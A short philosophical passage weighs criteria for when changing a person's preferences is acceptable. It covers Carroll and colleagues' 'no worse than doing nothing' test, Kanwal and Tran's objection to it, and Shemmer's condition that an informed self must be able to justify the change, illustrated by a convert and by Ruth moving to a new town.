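One could instead judge by people's initial preferences, but then Kate, the teenager who doesn't yet care about surgery, could never come to care about it for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran reject it as too conservative, because doing nothing always passes and the test would probably often recommend it.

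Shemmer's condition looks more promising. An informed self may advise a change only if it could in principle justify the change to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. The religious convert fails this test, because the information didn't require the conversion. Shemmer doesn't think the condition rescues Railton's theory of what is good for people. It also works for changes over time, however. Suppose a drug made Ruth love the new town. Afterwards she could tell her earlier self only that she would like it once she had taken the drug. If she had come to love the town by spending time in it, she could describe the people she had met and how often her parents came to stay, and her earlier self could check whether she cared about those things. But she might have equally good reasons to give if she had never moved.
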